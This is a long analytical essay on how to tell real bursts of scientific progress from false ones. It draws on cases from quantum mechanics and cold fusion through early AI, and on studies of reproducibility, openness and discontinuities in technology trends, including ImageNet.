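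Physicists still have no agreed theory of how the copper-oxide ceramics superconduct. McRae (2026), in *Researchers closing the gaps on high-temperature superconductors*, describes new evidence about the pseudogap, a state in which electrons lose some of their possible energies. The pseudogap seems to compete with superconductivity in these ceramics, though some physicists had thought it might help superconductivity arise. Uses have also come slowly. Engineers have put the ceramics into a few power cables and into powerful magnets, including those for experimental fusion reactors, but most hospital scanners still use older alloys cooled with liquid helium. Rohit Prasankumar, who worked on the 151 K result, says in SciTechDaily's *Scientists smash superconductivity record at normal pressure* that room temperature is still about 140 degrees away.

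This burst met the speed criterion for seven years. It also did well on return on effort, at least at first, and on accessibility, because a laboratory could make the new materials by grinding and baking common powders. Its breadth was moderate, since the same recipe led to many related ceramics but did not solve problems elsewhere in physics. It largely failed on persistence, and also on depth, because it disproved a supposed limit without providing an explanation. Physicists in 1926 could test their new theory on helium, but those in 1987 had no theory to test and could find better materials only by trial and error.

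### Polywater and cold fusion

In 1962 the Soviet chemist Nikolai Fedyakin reported that water vapour condensing in very thin glass tubes formed a liquid thicker than water and harder to freeze. Few people outside the Soviet Union paid attention until 1969, when an American group measured its spectrum, concluded that the water molecules had linked into larger ones and called it polywater. Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 445 publications on it, including 20 in 1968, 132 in 1970 and 13 in 1973. The last ones appeared in 1974.

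Polywater was ordinary water with impurities in it. Denis Rousseau of Bell Laboratories, who helped show this, found that its infrared spectrum resembled that of his own sweat. In *Case Studies in Pathological Science* (1992) he blamed the affair on a loss of objectivity. Correcting the error took eleven years from the first report, or about four from the American one. Throughout, nobody could make more than a tiny amount of polywater, which was a warning sign because it meant chemists could not easily check what was in it.

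Cold fusion went much faster. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The deuterium collected in a palladium electrode, and they said the cell gave off more heat than chemical reactions could explain. Most of the many groups that tried to repeat the experiment failed, and within months the prevailing view of cold fusion was strongly negative, according to *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026).

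A physicist could have objected on the first day that Fleischmann and Pons had reported far too few neutrons for the heat they claimed. When two deuterium nuclei fuse in the usual way, they release 3.65 million electronvolts on average, and about half of these fusions produce a neutron. One watt of heat therefore requires about 1.7 trillion fusions a second, which would produce nearly a trillion neutrons, enough to endanger anyone in the room. Fleischmann and Pons had reported millions of times fewer. Supporters replied that fusion inside a metal might release its energy differently. That was possible, but the claim then depended on two new effects instead of one.

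Messinger and colleagues treat the episode as an example of gatekeeping, in which a scientific community shuts out a subject and the people who work on it. They may be right about how others treated the researchers who carried on, but most early replication attempts had failed before the subject became disreputable.

The number of papers was a poor guide to what researchers had found. Ackermann reports 246 publications on cold fusion in 1989, 320 in 1990 and 177 in 1991, so the count peaked the year after opinion had turned against it. El'yashevich lists only 105 papers for the first eighteen months of quantum mechanics, though physics was a much smaller field then.

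Ackermann also tested six proposed marks of a failed burst. Four of them fitted both cases: a few founding papers, contributions from several disciplines, a rapid rise and fall in the number of authors, and a similar rise and fall in the number of publications. Having more authors per paper did not turn out to be a mark of failure, and the evidence on short, quickly published papers was mixed. But he compared the two bursts with science as a whole, not with bursts that succeeded. He mentions that the literature on pulsars, which are real, also began with founding papers in journals that publish quickly. The falls in authors and papers do distinguish a failed burst, but they are visible only after the burst is over.

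### AI before 2012

Artificial intelligence became a field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Muehlhauser (2016), who read the original sources of many old predictions for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov forty years after that prediction. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do".

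Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate this second forecast, because Simon added that humans would keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage. This is a fair point about employment, but it hardly weakens Simon's claim about what machines would technically be able to do, because comparative advantage concerns which jobs it pays to automate.

In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would begin to design better machines in 1978, and so set off an explosion in science. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994. His expected date had moved sixteen years later in only eight years, which was a reason to doubt his forecasts. Other researchers were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within twenty years,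 and 42 percent thought it would take more than fifty.

Early AI seemed to do well on breadth, since similar methods could play draughts, prove theorems and solve algebra problems. It also did well on accessibility, since students wrote some of the best-known programs, and it had a new method, searching through possible steps using rules of thumb. But these programs worked only on small problems. If a program has ten choices at each step, it must examine ten thousand sequences to look four steps ahead and a trillion to look twelve steps ahead. A computer a thousand times faster can therefore look only three steps further.

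James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician, emphasized this combinatorial explosion in a 1973 report to the British government's research council. He concluded that the field had not delivered what it promised, and the government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Others had seen problems earlier. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machine translation was mediocre and that doing it really well would require some notion of meaning. In 1966 an official American committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had published a long attack on the field's methods in 1965. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons, but isn't sure Dreyfus would have persuaded him at the time.

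The next boom was in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and apply them to a case. In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and Britain and the United States responded with their own programmes. By 1986 one expert system was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by checking the configurations of customers' computer orders. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions of dollars in 1988.

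Expert systems did what their builders claimed in some narrow tasks. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) explains why they did not go further. They gave unreliable answers near the limits of the subjects they covered, they could not learn, and people had to write and maintain all the rules by hand. They also tended to do only a small part of anyone's job. If diagnosis takes a tenth of a doctor's day, a program that halves diagnosis time saves 5 percent of the day. Companies built special computers to run these programs, but ordinary workstations soon overtook them. The Fifth Generation project also built specialized computers, designed for logical inference, but cheaper general-purpose machines had made them unattractive by the time the project ended in 1992.

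Expert systems did well on breadth of use and, for some firms, on return on effort, but badly on depth, and people said so at the time. In 1984 *Fortune* reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, two leading AI researchers, thought the systems relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computers were cheaper. That year a panel of senior researchers warned of an "AI winter" if expectations got too high, which gave the later slump its name. Spending kept rising for several more years.

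Karnofsky draws on Muehlhauser's work to answer people who dismiss AI forecasts because of past false alarms. He finds at least one period of over-optimism, before the mid-1970s, and little sign of another after that. Researchers since then have mostly forecast carefully, and the hype of the 1980s was more about useful products than human-level machines. This seems broadly right, although Muehlhauser calls his findings impressions and only skimmed some of the histories. AI's record therefore contains one large error about human-level intelligence and one commercial disappointment, fewer failures than its reputation suggests. That does not make the forecasts good, since Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from earlier ones that had already failed.

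### Periods that observers missed

The best-known example of missing a period of rapid progress comes from Albert Michelson, the American physicist who measured the speed of light. In 1894, at the opening of a physics laboratory in Chicago, he said that most of the great underlying principles of physics had probably been established. He added that an unnamed eminent physicist expected the future truths of physics to be found in the sixth place of decimals. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year. Radioactivity and the electron had been discovered by 1897, and Planck introduced the quantum in 1900.

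Michelson's remark was more careful than the usual version of it. He began by saying that it is never safe to deny that physics has more marvels in store, and he was arguing for precise measurement to people who had just paid for a laboratory. He was partly right about the method, since Planck arrived at the quantum because careful measurements of the light from hot bodies did not fit the existing formula. But Michelson underrated how much a small disagreement between measurement and theory could overturn. He had less excuse than most, because in 1887 he and Edward Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, and nobody had satisfactorily explained why.

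Shannon wrote in the same 1963 article that people make such mistakes because they predict from past trends and so cannot foresee the great and sudden changes in science.

In the decades when geologists rejected continental drift, they missed a correct idea rather than a period of rapid progress, since none was under way. Wegener had good evidence, including matching fossils and rock layers on opposite sides of the Atlantic. But he also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by more than ten metres a year, hundreds of times too fast. Critics were right to reject those figures, but many of them rejected the whole idea as well. The harm came in the 1960s, when magnetic evidence for drift appeared and most geologists had already made up their minds against it.

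Something similar happened in AI. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks (programs loosely modelled on brain cells) could not do certain tasks. Funding for neural networks then fell to almost nothing, although the proofs did not cover the more complex networks that AI now depends on.

### Which signs separated the cases

The table compares these bursts with the four successful periods on three signs.

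| Case | Rush of people or papers | Passed a test it could have failed | Went on to harder problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum mechanics | Yes, within a year | Yes, helium in 1926 | Yes |
| Molecular biology | Mostly after 1961 | Yes, the copying of DNA in 1958 | Yes |
| Plate tectonics | Mostly after 1966 | Yes, the magnetic profile of 1966 | Yes |
| Powered flight | Mostly after 1908 | Yes, the public flights of 1908 | Yes |
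| High-temperature superconductors | Yes, within months | Yes, other laboratories repeated the result | Only until 1993 |
| Polywater | Yes, after 1969 | No | No |
| Cold fusion | Yes, within weeks | No | No |
| Early AI | Growing field, great excitement | Sometimes, on small problems | No |
| Expert systems | Yes | Yes, in narrow tasks | No |

A rush of people and papers does not distinguish the successes from the failures, and if anything it came sooner in the failures. The opinions of leading figures were little better as a guide, since Simon was too hopeful and Michelson too cautious. Passing a test that the field could have failed is much more informative. Cold fusion quickly failed such tests, but superconductors and expert systems passed them. The successes differed from those two in that the same method went on to work on harder problems than the ones it started with. Quantum mechanics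 went from hydrogen to helium to molecules and metals within about two years, whereas the AI programs of the 1960s did not get from small puzzles to large ones. An observer needs several years to see whether a method will extend in this way, and in early AI it took more than a decade.

Nine cases are too few to establish any of this. Leaving out superconductors, which fall in between, there are four successes and four failures. A sign that appeared at random, with even odds in each case, would match all eight outcomes once in 256 tries, but someone who tried twenty unrelated signs would have about a 7 or 8 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. Hindsight is a bigger problem, because whoever fills in such a table already knows how each case ended. Helium now looks like a hard problem and draughts an easy one, but in 1960 many AI researchers believed that a machine that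 could play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. The list is also limited to famous cases. It leaves out bursts that faded without a scandal and slow fields that changed without anyone making a memorable wrong prediction, and there may be many more of these.

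## What working conditions let a field move fast?

It may take ten years to learn whether a new method will go on to solve harder problems, but observers can see how a field's researchers work much sooner. A sociologist, several astronomers and a number of statisticians have argued that certain tools and habits make a field move fast, almost regardless of what it studies. If they are right, observers can look for those tools and habits without waiting years for results.

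### Collins and research technologies

In 1994 the American sociologist Randall Collins tried to explain why the natural sciences in Europe had made discoveries quickly and agreed on them since about the seventeenth century, while sociology had done neither. He used the term "rapid-discovery science" for fields that did both.

Collins argued that discovery sped up in the seventeenth century because researchers had equipment they could copy and alter. Observation could not explain the change, because people had studied nature empirically long before then without making discoveries at that pace. Somebody builds a device, and others copy it, change a part and point it at something else, often with no theory of what they will find. Each version leads to the next, forming what Collins called a genealogy of research technology. For example, in 1609 Galileo heard of a Dutch spyglass that magnified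 about three times. He built a telescope that magnified about twenty times, and within months he had found four moons of Jupiter.

Researchers who keep modifying their equipment keep finding new phenomena, and finding one earns more prestige than winning an argument about a five-year-old result. Most researchers therefore move on, and older results become accepted partly because nobody is still disputing them. Researchers can agree on these older results while disagreeing about the newest ones, which helps explain why the quarrels of the 1920s did not slow physics down.

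Collins thought the social sciences lacked equipment that reveals unsuspected phenomena. He did not think they lacked data or scientific standards, or that political controversy was their main problem. A better questionnaire, for instance, seldom reveals anything unsuspected, so sociologists have less reason to stop reinterpreting old findings. Collins expected this to continue unless social scientists invented new research hardware. He saw some hope in equipment for studying face-to-face interaction and in artificial intelligence.

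*What ails the social sciences* (Works in Progress, 2021) gives a different explanation, that these fields have no unified theory and few outside users. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses with a method that confirms every true one and 5 percent of the false ones. If only one hypothesis is true, 50 of the 51 positive results are wrong. If a good theory leads them to a better set of hypotheses, of which 50 are true, slightly more than half of the about 98 positive results are right. Outside users add another check, because a company that builds on a false finding usually discovers the mistake. In economics, which has a dominant theory, two thirds of 18 experiments held up when repeated, compared with slightly more than a third of 100 in psychology.

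Those samples are small and concern reliability rather than speed. Economics may be more reliable than psychology without being a fast field. Collins's explanation fits molecular biology well, because progress there took off in 1961, when other laboratories could copy and vary Nirenberg's cell-free extract. It fits quantum mechanics only if a mathematical method counts as a technology. Counting it as one is reasonable, because physicists copied and modified Schrödinger's equation much as Galileo copied the spyglass. But if every method that other people can use is a technology, Collins is saying little more than that fields move fast when they have good methods.

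### Discoveries and new instruments

If Collins is right, discoveries should come soon after new equipment, and in astronomy they seem to. *Big and Small* (Ekers, 2010) reports a 1981 study by the astronomer Martin Harwit, who found that most important discoveries resulted from technical innovation, usually within five years of the new capability. The observers had often built the instruments themselves, and people trained outside astronomy were more likely to find new phenomena. Derek de Solla Price had already concluded that most advances in other sciences also follow new techniques.

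The five-year figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a field gets a new kind of instrument every few years, nearly every discovery will come within five years of one, even if the instrument played no part in it. A list of discoveries also leaves out the instruments that led to few discoveries. Some important tools were much older than five years when they mattered most. Crystallographers had been taking X-ray pictures for about forty years when Watson and Crick relied on such pictures to work out the structure of DNA.

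Price also thought that any one technology eventually reaches a ceiling, after which a field stays fast only if another technology replaces it. Particle accelerators are the standard example. Their energy rose ten-billion-fold in the sixty years from 1930, doubling about every 1.8 years. Each design improved quickly and then levelled off, and physicists kept up the pace by switching to another. An observer who followed only one design would have reported a slowdown, even though the field as a whole had not slowed.

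New instruments tend to cost more than the ones they replace. Victor Hess discovered cosmic rays in 1912 with an electroscope in a balloon, whereas today's observatories for studying them are international projects. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the radiation left over from the Big Bang in 1965 with one antenna at Bell Laboratories, but measuring it in detail took a NASA satellite and a large team. Price described a progression from the individual researcher to the institute, the national facility and the international one, with each step removing a limit on resources. Ekers finds the same pattern in radio astronomy, where purpose-built instruments account for fewer of the key discoveries than they once did. Discoveries can therefore continue in a field even as it becomes less accessible to newcomers.

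### A test on language research

Collins's other claim, that people in fast fields stop disputing old results, is harder to observe. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) looks for signs of it in how researchers cite each other in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with programs for handling human language. It covers 21,474 papers from the field's main archive, which span nearly forty years and contain 134,127 citations of other papers in that archive.

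Two trained annotators first labelled 1,969 citations by hand. They decided whether each cited work was essential to the new paper or only helped to position it among other research. They also gave each citation one of seven functions:

- background
- motivation
- use of a method or data
- extension of somebody else's work
- continuation of the authors' own work
- comparison or contrast
- future work

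Jurgens and colleagues added labels from an earlier study and trained a program to classify all the other citations, using clues such as each citation's surrounding words and the section of the paper it appeared in.

They reasoned that citations would change in two ways as a field turned into rapid-discovery science. Authors would use fewer citations to defend their work against alternatives, because their colleagues would already accept the problem and the approach. They would also draw more on the same papers for methods and comparisons, because the field's techniques build on those papers.

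Both changes appeared. The share of citations that made a comparison or contrast fell steadily over the years (correlation with year −0.90), while the share that positioned a paper fell less regularly (−0.45). Papers cited for their methods received more citations of that kind over time (0.89), as did papers cited for comparison (0.73). In 1991, researchers who wrote parsers (programs that work out the grammar of a sentence) compared them with a scattered set of earlier papers, none of which received more than three such citations that year. By 2000, most parser researchers made their comparisons with the same few papers.

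Positioning citations rose slightly between 2009 and 2011, when the main conferences stopped limiting the length of reference lists. Authors with unlimited space added proportionally more citations of this kind. The decline is clearer without the later years (−0.57).

Jurgens and colleagues don't date the shift precisely, but they connect it with the statistical methods and shared evaluations that spread through the field in the 1990s, so it was well under way before neural networks took over. Anyone who had measured these citations in 2009 would have seen a sign of a fast field several years before its most dramatic results. This is encouraging, but it is evidence from only one field, and nobody made the measurement at the time.

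The measurements are also rough. The program chose the right function about 59 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if it had labelled everything as background. Constant errors would make a trend harder to see but wouldn't create one. However, the program relied on wording and layout, which may have changed over forty years, so its errors may have changed too. The correlations show how regular the trends were, not how large. Papers would also have received more citations each year because the field was growing, though growth alone doesn't explain why the parsing citations became more concentrated.

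Fewer comparisons may mean that authors agree or that they have stopped checking. *Position* (2025) argues that machine learning conferences should set up a track for refutations because they have no official way to correct flawed work, which can leave researchers under an illusion of progress. By contrast, critics of polywater and cold fusion could publish in the same journals as the researchers they criticized.

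### Shared data, shared code and competition

Jurgens and colleagues expected language research to stay fast only if it kept its shared tasks and open software. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the Stanford statistician David Donoho bases a general theory of rapid progress on three similar practices: researchers publish their data, publish code that anyone can rerun exactly, and compete in challenges. In a challenge, everyone works on the same public data, a fixed rule scores the entries, and a leaderboard ranks them. When all three practices take almost no effort, he calls the result frictionless reproducibility.

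Suppose a group announces a program that reads 90 percent of the handwritten words in a public collection. A researcher elsewhere downloads it, reruns it within minutes and gets the same result. She changes one component, reaches 91 percent and posts her version, and others start from that. Nobody has to rely on a written description or argue about which program is better. This is close to Collins's mechanism, except that the equipment is software, which costs almost nothing to copy.

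Competitors could cheat by having their programs memorise the answers. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the usual protection, which is to let researchers do anything they like with one part of the data (the training set) but rank their programs on another part (the test set). Critics reply that researchers who compete on the same test set for years will eventually fit their programs to its quirks, and that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people compete on it.

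According to Donoho, fields that have only two of the three practices move noticeably more slowly. The table gives his examples.

| Missing practice | Example | What researchers cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges | Exploratory data analysis | Work on one agreed task |
| Shared code | The Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings | Build on each other's programs |
| Shared data | Clinical research on private patient records | Test their methods on the same cases |

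Donoho does not measure the rate of progress in any of these fields, and two cases from elsewhere in his paper fit his theory badly. The first is the COVID-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and others had vaccine candidates very soon afterwards. They had shared data and shared code, but no challenge. The second is protein structure prediction, which has had a regular contest since 1994. Donoho says that this contest has followed all three practices rigorously, yet progress was gradual until DeepMind entered with deep learning and a great deal of computing power. That jump owes at least as much to the new method and the money behind it as to sharing, though Donoho could rightly answer that sharing was still clumsy in the 1990s.

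A better test would follow a single field before and after it adopted the practices. Cognitive science is a candidate. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) urges the field to adopt them, and cites a large replication study in which 38 percent of the code was unusable and researchers could reproduce only 31 percent of the analyses. If these figures improved greatly but discoveries came no faster, that would be evidence against Donoho's claim.

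### Could another method have replaced deep learning?

Donoho also claims that the practices mattered more than the method that benefited from them. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, became prominent after a network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012. If another method had won, he argues, the money and talent would have gone to it, and researchers would have improved it just as they improved deep learning. He points out that in earlier challenges, researchers had used older techniques to recognize fingerprints, faces and voices at human level, and he says a different design could have matched AlexNet in 2012.

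The design he has in mind comes from *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019). It begins with a scattering transform, a series of mathematical filters designed by hand rather than learned from examples. It then describes the filtered image with a learned dictionary of patterns and passes the description to a small neural network, which names the object. This system beat AlexNet on ImageNet. *Scaling the Scattering Transform* (2017) had already matched AlexNet with a related design, which got 43.0 percent of the images wrong, compared with AlexNet's 43.1 percent.

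These results show that a network could do without some of what AlexNet learned. But they came five and seven years after the 2012 contest, when researchers knew much more about training networks. Both systems are also deep networks that learn from labelled images, so if either had won in 2012, the winner would still have been a form of deep learning.

Matching AlexNet would not have been enough, because its successors soon did far better on images and similar networks also worked for speech, translation, the game of Go and proteins. The fingerprint and voice systems are better evidence for Donoho's argument, because they improved without deep learning, but each handled one narrow task. A fair test would give a rival method the same investment for ten years, and nobody is likely to pay for that. The practices probably sped up whatever worked, and deep learning happened to work on an unusually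 wide range of problems.

Convenience may still have influenced which methods researchers chose. Donoho suspects that they neglect older methods based on decision trees, which often suit tables of data better, partly because the shared code for deep learning is more polished. He also watched the software package Seurat take over the analysis of gene activity in single cells. Within a few meetings, his collaborator went from asking whether to trust it to saying that no one would take them seriously without it. He attributed this mainly to Seurat's ease of use and attractive plots. Ease of use can therefore help a field converge quickly, but not necessarily on the best method.

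### Replies to Donoho

The journal printed sixteen replies with the article. In one of them, *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) agrees that people move forward more easily when they can repeat an analysis at the press of a button, and adds that inventors have to be more careful when they make a method usable by strangers. His colleague Jessica Hullman accepts that sharing has helped machine learning, but wonders how much of the apparent success comes from fitting programs to the standard benchmarks. She had just seen a graph showing that programs' resistance to deliberately misleading inputs had hardly improved in seven or eight years, even though researchers in that area had also been competing on shared benchmarks.

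A commenter on Gelman's post thought Donoho was naive about incentives. Privacy law protects medical and educational data, and a company will keep its code secret if it expects to gain more from secrecy than from sharing. The commenter compared the belief that sharing must win to the belief that democracy and capitalism must prevail. More contributors may not always help, since Johan Chu and James Evans have found that new ideas struggle for attention in very large fields.

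The computer scientist Benjamin Recht is closer to Donoho's view. In *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), he calls frictionless reproducibility the main driver of progress in machine learning and thinks that compulsory significance tests would have stifled it. He agrees with a commenter that the field's papers have become advertisements for pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. In his view, readers don't need ninety pages of robustness checks because they can run the code and judge the results themselves. His case against conventional statistics rests largely on his own reading of the field's history, and he doesn't compare machine learning with a field that relied on those methods. His argument also depends on open code, data and models, and greater openness in these is the only rule he would impose on researchers.

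### Openness and access in AI today

Leading AI companies have been moving away from openness. In 2023 Donoho complained that the large laboratories, apart from Meta's, often kept their data and models to themselves. Two years later Recht passed on a warning from researcher David Pfau that companies were moving towards giving up publishing altogether.

Donoho expected the companies' advantage to be temporary. He argued that they were staying ahead by spending more on computing. Training costs had risen a hundredfold or thousandfold in the previous decade, and he thought they could not do so again in the next. He also expected outsiders who shared their work to soon overtake each new result. That decade is not over, so his forecast about costs can't be judged yet.

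The best AI models currently come from companies that report their scores on public benchmarks but keep most of their code and training data private. This resembles the Netflix Prize, which Donoho put among the slower arrangements, yet the models have kept improving quickly. Money may make up for the lack of sharing, or a big company may be able to follow all three practices internally, with hundreds of researchers using the same code, data and tests. Either way, a field that grew fast through public sharing may not need it to stay fast. But outsiders can no longer check results by rerunning the code, so their agreement means less than it did.

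He was partly right about outsiders catching up. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the numbers it learned in training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in May 2026 that such models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so the leading companies cannot keep an ability to themselves for long. But a follower can stay four months behind indefinitely without contributing any ideas to the leaders. Some followers are also large companies, as Meta was when it released its Llama models.

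A downloadable model also falls far short of what Donoho asked for, because the training data and code are usually missing. Recht thinks that researchers who adapt an open-weight model can learn only a limited amount from it without knowing what text it was trained on, and that those who test clever instructions on a closed model are studying somebody's commercial software. He also says that training a small model on the orbits of planets reveals nothing about large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text. That seems too strong as a general rule about small experiments, since many methods worked on small models before anyone tried them on large ones. But some behaviour may appear only in large models, and an outsider with a small budget can't find out which.

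AI easily met the accessibility criterion in 2012, when two students and their professor at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two gaming graphics cards. It now meets the criterion only in part. Newcomers can adapt open-weight models, devise tests and find new uses, and some of this work may prove important. But outside the large AI companies, very few people can try a new training method at full scale. Donoho put the largest laboratories' yearly spending on training at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2023, soon to be billions, far beyond any university laboratory's budget.

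Astronomy also became expensive, but it stayed more open to outsiders. Small teams can use a large shared telescope for their own projects, and Ekers regards this as one of the main differences between astronomy and particle physics, where huge teams work on a few questions. Vine and McKenzie had similar freedom in plate tectonics because they could use other people's data. Outside researchers in AI have no comparable way to run their own experiments on training the most capable models.

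## What can records of performance show?

Good working conditions make fast progress more likely, but they do not show that it has begun. The frontier record gives more direct evidence. It is the best result anyone has achieved so far on a fixed performance measure, such as the top speed of an aircraft or the share of photographs that a program labels wrongly. A result far ahead of the earlier trend is a discontinuity, or jump, and one can measure its size in the years of past progress it equals. If the trend becomes steeper and stays steeper, that is a growth-rate change. This second pattern is the sign that a field has entered a fast period, but jumps are much easier to see.

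### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, partly by offering a bounty and searching online for steep graphs. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how its researchers then measured the jumps:

1. Choose a metric that the technology should have affected, and collect the best known result at each date.
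2. For each new result, decide whether the earlier ones look more like a straight line or an exponential curve, and calculate their average pace.
3. Divide the new gain by that pace, which gives the gain in years of past progress.
4. Subtract the years that passed since the last record.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump in a record by the years of progress at the previous rate that it represents. In its example, a record had been rising by two units a year. It stood at 600 units five years ago, and a new result raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the previous rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the jump is measured in doublings. A record that has doubled every ten years and suddenly rises eightfold has gained three doublings, or thirty years of progress.

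AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend. After two unusually fast results in a row, the researchers generally start a new, steeper trend at the third. A lasting speedup therefore appears in their data as one or two jumps, and later results at the faster pace count as normal.

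The size of a jump depends heavily on the curve chosen in the second step. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships, the best series available, it came about 400 years early. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards infinity at a fixed date, and compared with that curve the ship was only 11 or 13 years early.

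### Jumps in 38 trends

The investigation covered 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress, and ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust. These included the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the ceramic superconductors of 1987 and the first nuclear weapons. The jump from nuclear weapons equalled about seven thousand years of progress in energy released per weight of explosive. On average, large robust jumps accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in a trend.

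These figures are best treated as upper bounds on how often jumps occur in technology generally, because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain them. The bounds are only rough, since the researchers studied some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps at other times.

The number of jumps also depended on the metric. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for other metrics. One customer with an unusual aim can set a record for a feature. For example, in the First World War, Germany built the Paris Gun, which fired shells about 25 miles high when the previous known record was about one mile. The gun was inaccurate and carried a small payload. A jump is stronger evidence of progress when many people have been trying hard to improve the metric.

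Grace noticed that the pace of progress changed fairly sharply at least once in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 such a change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it. Part of the overlap is arithmetic, because a sharp change in growth rate will nearly always look like a jump at first. Suppose a record that has risen by one unit a year starts rising by ten, and is measured every two years. The first result on the new trend is 20 units higher, which is 20 years' progress at the old rate in two years, so it counts as an 18-year jump.

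A jump in performance is often followed by a lasting change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts found that 14 of the 20 trends with a jump also changed pace sharply at one. Of the 18 trends without a jump, at most one changed pace sharply. This is probably because many jumps come from a new kind of device that improves faster than the old one. Aircraft had been improving faster than ships for years, but ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919 because no aircraft could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. When one could, the record rose about fourfold at once, and aircraft kept getting faster. Anyone who had tracked the range and speed of aircraft separately could have predicted this jump.

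A new record is sometimes followed by a long period without another. On many measures, it took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship than the *Great Eastern*. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### The ImageNet result of 2012

AI Impacts' investigation did not count AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest because the jump was too small. Programs in this contest sort photographs into a thousand categories, and a program makes an error if the right label is not among its five guesses. The figures up to 2014 come from the organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), and the last two come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

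| Year | Winner's error (%) | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | – | – |
| 2011 | 25.8 | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4 | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7 | 4.7 | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57 | 3.1 | 47% |
| 2017 | 2.25 | 1.3 in two years | 37% in two years |

Karnofsky estimates that the error rate falls about 3 points in a typical year, so the 9.4-point drop in 2012 was roughly three years' progress at once. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also estimates a jump of three years. It uses the 2.4 points gained in 2011 as the yearly rate, which makes 9.4 points equal to 3.9 years of progress, about three more than the one year that had passed. But removing another point is harder when a program already makes few errors. Measuring progress by the logarithm of the error rate gives a jump of four years,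 and measuring it by the reciprocal gives six.

The progress after AlexNet was much more remarkable than AlexNet's own jump. The 2011 winner had cut the previous winner's error rate by 9 percent, while the winners of the three contests after AlexNet each cut it by 29 to 47 percent. At the 2011 pace, the winning error rate would have reached 2.25 percent in about 2038 rather than 2017. The 2015 winner also made fewer errors than a trained person, whose error rate was 5.1 percent. The size of a jump is therefore a poor test of whether a fast period has begun. A long advance followed AlexNet's jump of three to six years, but nothing comparable followed the *Great Eastern*, which was 400 years early by the usual reckoning.

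An observer in 2012 had better evidence than the trend. The runner-up used older methods and made 26.2 percent errors, slightly more than the previous year's winner, so the whole gain came from one new method. The winning network also won the contest's other established task, locating the object in the picture. These results didn't guarantee further gains, but they suggested that the method mattered more than the trend line.

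The 2013 ImageNet contest drew 24 teams, more than the previous three contests combined, and most of them used networks like AlexNet. The later gains in accuracy therefore reflect more effort as well as a better method, and error rates alone can't show how much each contributed.

### Why records come in bursts

AI Impacts compared single results with the past. Yin and Wang studied how records follow one another in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, a preprint from May 2026. They collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks and used each attempt's score to tell whether it set a new record.

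| Source of attempts | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
| DREAM contests in computational biomedicine | 70 | 15,529 |
| Kaggle data science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| TopCoder data science contests | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on very hard computing problems | 19 | 45,914 |
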